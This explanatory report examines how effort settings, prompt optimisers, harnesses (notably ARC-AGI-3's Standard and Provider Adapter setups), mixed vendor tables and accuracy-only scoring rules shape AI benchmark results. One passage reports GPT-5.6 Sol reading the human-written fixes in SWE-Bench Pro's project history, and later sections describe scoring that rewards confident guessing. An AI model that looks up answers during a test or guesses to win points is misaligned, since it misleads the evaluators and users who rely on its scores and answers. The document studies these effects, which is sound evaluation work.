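Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering and, for agents, how much work they do. Raising it often improves scores, but not for every model. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business data tasks, reports that moving from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points for GPT-6 and Claude models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max gained nothing beyond medium. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, moving from low to high effort improved the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0% on the same 200 questions.

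*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings in eight models. More effort usually raised the total score, but models also failed some tasks that they had solved with less. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, and a further experiment with four runs suggests that chance could explain such reversals. The increase in cost is clearer, with the highest effort costing up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every setting.

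More effort can also lead a model to look for the answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the project history contained the human-written fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol read the relevant fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of more effort therefore came from contamination during the test.

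Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only if a check shows the first answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and reduced the cost by 17.4%. But this method allows two attempts instead of the usual one, and it requires knowing whether the first failed. On a mathematics or science test with fixed answers, such a check amounts to having the answer key. The researchers acknowledge that many users have no reliable check.

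Comparing models at the same effort setting is better than ignoring effort. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the intended meaning of a word, found that its top three models kept the same order when it compared them all at high effort. However, developers implement these settings differently. Some models are trained to stay within a length budget, while others have their reasoning cut off. "High" may therefore mean very different amounts of computation, so reporting the computation used for each score would be more informative.

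### Letting software write the prompt

Developers can automate the search for a good prompt. Early prompt optimisers such as APE and OPRO had a language model write many instructions and kept those that scored best. Newer ones, such as GEPA and TextGrad, also learn from mistakes:

1. Run the model on practice questions with known answers.
2. Show its replies and their marks to a second model, which suggests a better prompt.
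3. Test the new prompt, and repeat the process with the most promising versions.
4. Choose the prompt that scores best on a validation set, then use it on the separate test set.

The model's parameters never change. The optimiser needs questions similar to those in the test, which a public benchmark often supplies, but it doesn't need the test answers.

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of another model's attempts and then write prompts for it. The prompts raised the second model's scores by 16.8 points on a set of puzzles, 12.2 on a reasoning test and 41.4 on a planning test where it had started at about 5%. Most developers would probably get smaller gains. The researchers chose tests on which more reasoning helped a lot and ran the second model at low effort, so prompts that made it reason more carefully could improve its scores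 substantially.

### When tuning makes a comparison unfair

Tuning on public examples is ordinary development. A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims will also try different prompts on old claims and keep the best one. It may get a similar improvement if it can repeat the developer's method on its own data, though a prompt written for a benchmark's puzzles probably won't help it sort claims.

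A developer can make its model look better than its rivals by tuning its own model and testing the others with default settings. Suppose two models both score 70% by default and 75% after tuning. A chart that shows one at 75% and the other at 70% makes the first look more capable, even though they score the same when prepared the same way. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, warns that a developer may search extensively for good settings and use the highest effort for its new model, while reporting older or lower-effort results for competitors.

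Prompt choice alone can change a ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Choosing the prompts to favour one model could put any of the six in first place, including those that came last with the default prompts. Even when only one developer tuned its prompt, its model could move several places.

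Readers often can't tell how much tuning a score involved. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found that only 13% stated the elicitation budget. An evaluator could make comparisons fairer by giving every model the same number of practice questions, prompt trials and attempts, and the same spending limit. Each model could then have the prompt that suits it best, and its developer wouldn't gain an advantage by trying harder.

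## The harness: tools, memory and control code around the model

A harness sends a word problem to a model and reads one reply, but it may exchange hundreds of messages with an agent during a single task. It also controls which tools the agent can use, what information the agent keeps from one step to the next and when it has to stop. Small faults add up over many steps. If a harness causes a fatal error in 1% of steps, an agent that would otherwise solve every 50-step task will finish only 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%, of them.

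### What the harness controls

Tools are the most visible part of the harness. A programmer at a command line can open a long file and scroll to the right function, but when a language model prints the whole file, irrelevant code fills much of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). SWE-agent, a 2024 harness for fixing software bugs, gave the model special commands for searching a project, viewing part of a file and editing it. According to Marie, the harness improved GPT-4 Turbo's result by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

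More elaborate tools don't always help. ARC Prize described the three leading entries halfway through its 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. The winner, from Tufa Labs, let a 27-billion-parameter model write and run its own Python code, and the team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had all these extra features switched off.

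The harness also has to turn the model's reply into an action. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the documentation for ARC-AGI-3's testing software, a model can either name an action in ordinary text or send a structured command containing exactly one action. If the structured command is invalid, the harness prompts the model again. A stricter harness could count the invalid command as a failure, even if the model had chosen a sensible move.

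Testers also need a rule for technical failures, and that rule can change over time. In 2025, ARC Prize counted o3's missing answers as wrong. In June 2026, timeouts stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from finishing ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort, and ARC Prize published no score for that setting.

Memory is less visible than tools but can matter more. A model usually has access only to what the current request contains, so the harness must resend any earlier information the model needs. Reasoning models produce private reasoning before their visible reply, and a harness can keep both or only the reply.

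A long task eventually produces more text than fits in the context window. The simplest remedy is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. Another is compaction, in which the model replaces the history with a summary that may leave out something important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 launch announcement, gives the example of a coding agent that loses the details of why an earlier fix failed. A harness can also save the full history in a file and let the model search it.

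Limits on time, money and actions can end a task before the model has finished. ARC Prize stops a model on an ARC-AGI-3 level after five times as many actions as a typical person needed. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn very few points anyway. However, a model must complete the levels in order, so a stopped model also loses the chance to score on later levels, which count for more.

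Terminal tasks also depend on the machine. Suppose an agent has to build a large program, and the usual method needs 3 gigabytes of memory. If the harness allows 2 gigabytes, the computer will kill the build, and only an agent that finds a method that uses less memory will pass. With 4 gigabytes, the usual method works. The instructions and hidden tests are the same, but on the smaller machine the task also measures whether the agent can work around a shortage of memory.

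*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that had to run a 176-billion-parameter model on one graphics card within nine hours. Much of the work went into making the model smaller and faster, for example by storing its numbers less precisely and not processing the same text repeatedly. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It also used additional training, so the speed improvements account for only part of the result.

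### ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 has the best-documented harness effects of any current benchmark. On each turn, the model receives the game screen as a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that stand for colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave each model a short prompt and no tools. It told the model in the prompt that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize called this testing without a harness, although its software still determined what the models could remember. ARC Prize now calls this setup the Standard harness.

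ARC Prize also tried richer harnesses. It hired researchers to build them with three public games in mind, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One of these, the Duke harness, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that the models can read the grid and send actions correctly, since Opus 4.6 nearly mastered a game once it had suitable help. That seems right. The second is that a specially built harness does well on games its designers have seen but not on unfamiliar ones. These two results don't support that, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, yet the harness succeeded on TR87 and failed on BP35. The results show that the benefit can vary enormously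 from game to game.

The first documented change to the Standard harness came in June. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1". Only the visible reply carried over, so these models began each turn without notes on what they had learned. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a new prompt that explicitly told models they could carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because this would have cost about $40,000.

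The March scores therefore depended partly on whether a model happened to write out its reasoning in its replies. This probably changed the overall result little, since every model scored below 1%. But it makes the order of the four models almost meaningless, and some of a GPT model's improvement between spring and summer may have come from the new prompt.

Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the semi-private games in June and 4.9% on the public ones. ARC Prize explained that it had deliberately made the public games easier.

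### OpenAI changes two settings

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The result puzzled the company's researchers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. They studied its attempts at the public games and published their explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

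They found two problems with the official harness. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so a few dozen screens are enough to reach that limit. In a long game, the model would no longer see the early moves from which it had learned the controls.

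OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

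The model and the games were the same in both runs, so the 25-point gain is good evidence that the harness mattered. It is weaker evidence of how Sol compared with its rivals. On the semi-private games with the official harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* instead compared Opus 5's score from a few days earlier with Sol's 38.3%, which came from the public games and OpenAI's own harness.

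It is difficult to adjust for the different games because ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* and the June announcement describe the public games as easier. The foundation's current testing policy says they are harder and that a system should normally score higher on the semi-private set. ARC Prize allows a difference of up to 15 points when it verifies outside entries. The safest comparisons use the same set of games throughout.

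### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used memory features that OpenAI had built for its models to preserve their private reasoning between turns and compact long histories. ARC Prize reports the results at six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

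| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effort setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation of the July result. If the harness discards the model's thinking after each move, the model must redo it, and a higher effort setting gives it more room to do so. When the harness keeps the thinking, the model can build on it.

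With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation. It also normally runs each setting only once, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

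OpenAI's launch announcement listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. All three scores came from semi-private games, but only Astra had used the adapter. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with different settings, but many readers missed it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

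TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and switching to the adapter added another 37. Most of the difference between 7.8% and 99.9% therefore appears without the adapter. This split isn't exact, because nobody has published Sol's semi-private score with the adapter. If the adapter had raised Sol to 40%, Astra's lead would be about 60 points with the adapter, compared with 55 on the Standard harness.

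Spending limits may also have affected the comparison. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and in June the foundation said it would start limiting the cost of each game, but all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more than $17,000. If the limits ended some of an earlier model's games, the comparison favours Astra.

### How the harness changes the ranking

By November, several models were close to the maximum score with an adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score of the three, which Faisal gives as 81.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had reported it as 79% in November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

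ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. That is far above both of the model's reported Standard scores, so it presumably comes from an adapter run. The table below summarizes the history. "Withheld" means the semi-private games.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Withheld | 0.5% | – |
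| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Withheld | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Withheld | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Withheld | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Withheld | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Withheld | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Withheld | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Withheld | 70.3% | 100% |

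Changing the harness changes which model comes first. On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by at least 8 points and Gemini 4 Argon by about 30. With the adapter, Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2 points and is level with Gemini 4 Argon.

The benefit of the adapter also varies between models, from under 20 points for Fable 5.2 to almost 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, so readers cannot estimate a model's adapter score by adding a fixed amount to its Standard score. With the adapter, the leading models now score so close to 100% that the games can no longer separate them.

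### ARC Prize's case and OpenAI's

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure what a model can do on problems nobody has prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against two kinds of system. The first has a harness that someone built with knowledge of the public games and then tested on those games. To show how little such a score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The second has a harness with strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. With enough human advice, a model can score highly on the benchmark without improving at anything else, and the score then partly measures the skill of the people who wrote the advice.

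ARC Prize compares a model taking its official test to a person who walks into its testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. People can solve the games under these conditions, so ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should too. Giving every company's model the same minimal interface also makes the scores easier to compare.

OpenAI replies that choosing a minimal interface also affects the result. Its models are trained to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as part of the conversation, as they do in ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning puts the model in a situation it did not encounter in training and most customers never create. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators use the settings in its products.

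The comparison with human test-takers supports OpenAI on this point. A person in the testing centre gets no notes or tools but remembers what they were thinking before their last move. A model on the Standard harness retains only what it wrote in its reply, so keeping its private reasoning as well brings the conditions closer to those of the human test.

ARC Prize can answer that a model in the Standard harness can still remember the rules it discovers by writing them down. Fable 5.2 evidently does this well enough to score around 80%. Astra developed a compact notation for its notes, recording the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. The Standard harness therefore measures both how well a model plays the games and how well it chooses what to write down. The second skill is useful in many jobs, but a developer whose products keep the model's reasoning automatically has had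 less reason to train for it.

The official harness also may not have been neutral in July. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface, even though both scores were official.

### Does general memory differ from a game strategy?

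In reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that are available to all of a company's customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He admitted that this could create a parity problem, since companies offer different settings.

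This was more permissive than the position in March, when *ARC-AGI-3* warned that even the choice of tools in a harness could artificially raise scores. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it looked at Sol's failures on the public games, identified two settings that would help, and turned them on. The settings are general, but OpenAI selected them after studying the benchmark, so they count as both benchmark-specific optimisation and ordinary engineering.

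OpenAI tried the settings on public games in July, but the gain carried over to semi-private games. ARC Prize found an even larger gain there in September, though with a newer model. Private reasoning also contains nothing about any particular game until the model has played it. A customer who uses Codex to repair software gets the same kind of memory, although the games don't measure how much it improves that work.

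By contrast, a harness that includes an instruction to look for a locked door and a key supplies part of the answer before the game begins, and it would be useless in a game without doors. Between these extremes, harnesses differ by degree.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that falls between general-purpose and benchmark-specific. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan moves. Scientists work in a similar way, and the method contains no facts about specific games. But it suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Writing a program that predicts how an angry customer will respond to an email would be much harder.

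With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, where it had scored 13.3% officially and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Part of this increase came from how Zeng and colleagues selected the scores. They first ran Sol at extra-high effort, then used maximum effort to rerun every game on which it had scored below 80, and kept the better result. A system equally likely to score 60 or 90 on any game would average 75. Rerunning the games where it scored 60 and keeping the better score would raise the average to 82.5 without any improvement in the system.

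Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports another high score. Strands, which publishes software for building agents, gave Opus 5 tools for reading files and running commands. It says this is the same minimal harness developers use in their products. The tools are general, but the software around them was partly specific to the benchmark. It saved the current game board in one file, logged every move in another, and told the model to write its next actions in a format made for these games.

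Strands compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%. Its run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score came from the semi-private games. The company concludes that a harness can bring out much more of a model's ability, which is probably correct given the results for Sol and Astra. But the 70-point gap reflects both the harness and any difference between the two sets of games.

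Results on public games can also mislead the people who build harnesses. The third-placed entrant in the June stage of ARC Prize's competition found that these results did not reliably predict leaderboard scores, which come from hidden games. Even a harness with no game-specific facts can suit the public games better than other games, because its designer kept the features that happened to work on the public ones.

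The boundary between harness and model also moves over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique for GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will also be built into models. If that happens, a future model may keep its own searchable notes by default, and a test that removes them will seem as artificial as one that forbids step-by-step reasoning does now.

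ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores. The adapter score is more relevant to Codex users, because Codex has similar memory features. If a company's software discards the model's reasoning between requests, the Standard score is the better guide unless the company follows OpenAI's advice and changes the software.

### Agents that improve their own harness

The loop that automatically improves a prompt, described in the previous section, can also improve a harness. The software changes the tools, the memory or the code that controls what happens next, then keeps the versions that score best.

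An agent can make similar changes while it works. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that stores memories, writes reusable skills, assigns work to other agents and rewrites its own prompt during a task. The system started two Pokémon games without hand-made tools or earlier memories, and Karten later adapted it for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's competition entry also kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts for each game.

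When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model built a small library for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols, and wrote a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. In the Strands run, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games.

The timing of these changes matters. If an agent starts a new game with general tools and writes a maze solver because it has discovered a maze, it has learned during the test, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. But if the developer has already tried hundreds of harnesses on the public games and kept the best, much of the adaptation took place before the test. The final code might look similar in both cases, so evaluators can tell them apart only if they know what the harness contained when the game began.

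ARC Prize still treats self-written tools as a separate condition, because its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. It attributes Astra's results in that setup to the model and its tools together.

### Tables that combine different setups

The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's launch table was one of several mixed comparisons that month. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first week of September 2026, and each published a table of scores. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the new models scored as follows:

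- Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta: 75.4%
- GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI: 74.1%
- Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google: 73.7%
- Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic: 67.4%

Marie, who compared the companies' methods behind these scores, found that nobody had run all four models under the same conditions. Google and Meta ran their own models and took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 was identical to the one in Anthropic's own report. The first three scores are within two points of one another, so a small difference in tools or time limits could change their order.

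Copying a rival's published score is reasonable if the test conditions match. It can be fairer than rerunning the rival's model, which a company may do badly because it doesn't know the best settings. But conditions can differ even on the same benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can use ordinary computer programs, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. Google copied Anthropic's figure.

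OpenAI's table had a third score for the same model, 70.2%. According to a footnote, the benchmark's own team got this score by running Claude with the official settings on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's figure came from modified tasks and modified grading. Someone who compared Anthropic's 75.4% with the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for Astra would conclude that Opus 5 was better at using computers. With the official settings and the offline tasks, Astra was ahead by 2.4 points.

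The differences were much larger on AutomationBench's business tasks:

| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Meta's figures are roughly double the others for both models. Marie thinks this is more likely due to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring than to any difference in the models. Opus 5 is ahead in all three tables, so the order of these two models seems fairly secure, but their scores are much less so. Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's table, well above Opus 5's 26.9% there but below the 50.3% that Opus 5 scored in Meta's. A company deciding whether an agent can handle its invoices would get a very different idea of how often Opus 5 fails depending on which table it read.

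## Optimising for the scoring rule

A developer can learn from a scoring rule which behaviour earns points. The rule has to be simple enough for a program to apply to thousands of replies, so it usually only roughly matches what users want. Where the two differ, a developer can raise the score by training a model to do something its users would not choose.

### Why a guess always pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. But a doctor who asks about a drug dose would usually prefer the model to admit that it doesn't know rather than guess.

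In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading helps explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. They trace the errors to pretraining, since a model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from other people's birthdays, but argue that grading helps the errors survive later training. Developers choose between models and methods partly by benchmark score, and a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty.

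*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But it also answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often. When the prompt told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

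The same paper reviews ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, though a grader following its instructions could still rate "I don't know" below a reply containing factual errors.

Training often uses the same scoring rule. In verl's GSM8K tutorial, for example, only a correct answer earns a reward, so the model gains nothing by declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that models trained this way learn to give a number whether or not it is right, and carry the habit over to other tasks.

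Changing the reward does change how often a model declines to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. The model had rarely declined before. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The model could have earned the maximum reward by declining every question. According to the researchers, it didn't do so because keeping its confident answers required a smaller change in its behaviour.

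### Setting a price for errors

A benchmark can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs L points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, the designers set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L, which gives

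L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in exams with negative marking. They also want the change made to the benchmarks developers already compete on. They think a separate test of false statements would do little if the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses.

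To see how the rule affects a developer's decisions, the *Nature* version tests a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers twice and declines if it finds that the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the technique lowered GPT-5's score on SimpleQA from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same reversal. When the prompt stated the rule, the technique helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

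The models followed the rule poorly even when it was stated. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but without the technique all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

Smaller models respond even less to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to how the option to abstain was worded rather than to the threshold.

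The models might have been bad at judging their own confidence, so Moon also ran a test in which the prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A developer could instead have software compare the model's estimated confidence with the threshold. That worked better at 0.5, but the estimates needed adjusting on questions with known answers, and an adjustment made on one set did not reliably work on another.

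A benchmark that reports only how often a model declines to answer could be as easy to optimise for as one that reports only accuracy. A developer could train the model to say "I abstain" whenever the prompt offers that phrase as an option.

### A leaderboard that subtracts errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, already penalises wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. Models are told in the prompt that declining is better than being wrong, but not by how much.

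At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the main ranking with a score of 4.8 and 36% accuracy because it made fewer errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the top score had reached 67 by late 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% accuracy. The later score is from a revised version of the benchmark, from which the organisers had removed questions that had become too easy.

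This test also meets part of Kalai and colleagues' demand, since by June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) was counting it towards its general Intelligence Index. Developers who want a high ranking there now have a reason to train models to decline to answer. The incentive is still crude, because every question carries the same penalty of 1, which makes a guess with a 55% chance of being right worthwhile. That chance may be good enough for a quiz, but it is far too low for a drug dose.

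The site also ranks models by "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model can keep this rate low by declining to answer almost every question. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but this is little evidence of how much it knows.

### Multiple choice gives away part of the answer

On a four-option test, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. If it can rule out two wrong options on each question it doesn't know, it will score about 80%. Ruling out options takes some knowledge, but when a user asks the same question without listing options, the model has none to rule out.

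Some exams subtract a third of a point for each wrong answer on four-option questions, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. Guessing still helps someone who can eliminate options. Choosing between two remaining answers gains an average of ½ − ½ × ⅓, or a third of a point. Using ten options without a penalty, as MMLU-Pro does, reduces the average gain from a blind guess to a tenth of a point but makes elimination more useful.

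The options can also contain clues, because question writers often produce wrong options by altering the right one. Suppose a question about the year of an event offers 1912, 1914, 1814 and 1941. Three of these look like small alterations of 1914, so a test-taker who has not read the question might reasonably choose 1914.

In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four language models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test items alone did not appear to explain the results. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which requires knowledge of the subject, so not all of the gain came from careless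 question writing.

The experiment shows that the clues exist and that models can use them. It doesn't show how many points they add when a model is also given the question, because a model that can already answer correctly doesn't need them. Training on many multiple-choice questions could teach a model to use these clues, along with the letter format discussed earlier, even if its developer didn't intend it.

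### Longer answers win votes

Tests without an answer key often use people, as on Chatbot Arena, or a language model, as in AlpacaEval, to judge which reply is better. Both kinds of judge tend to favour long replies, so a developer can raise a model's score by making its replies longer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues measured the effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by changing only the instructions to a version of GPT-4. They compared the resulting replies with the model's ordinary ones, which would score 50% by definition. The model won 22.9% of the time when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for more detail.

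They then fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices that included the difference in length, and used it to estimate how often each system would win if the replies were equally long. The range shrank to about 10 points (41.9% to 51.6%). The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's, but this is limited reassurance because the Arena's voters also prefer longer replies.

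Chatbot Arena's organisers made a similar correction in *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). They added response length and counts of headings, lists and bold phrases to the formula that turns votes into ratings. Length had about eight times as much influence as any formatting feature. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

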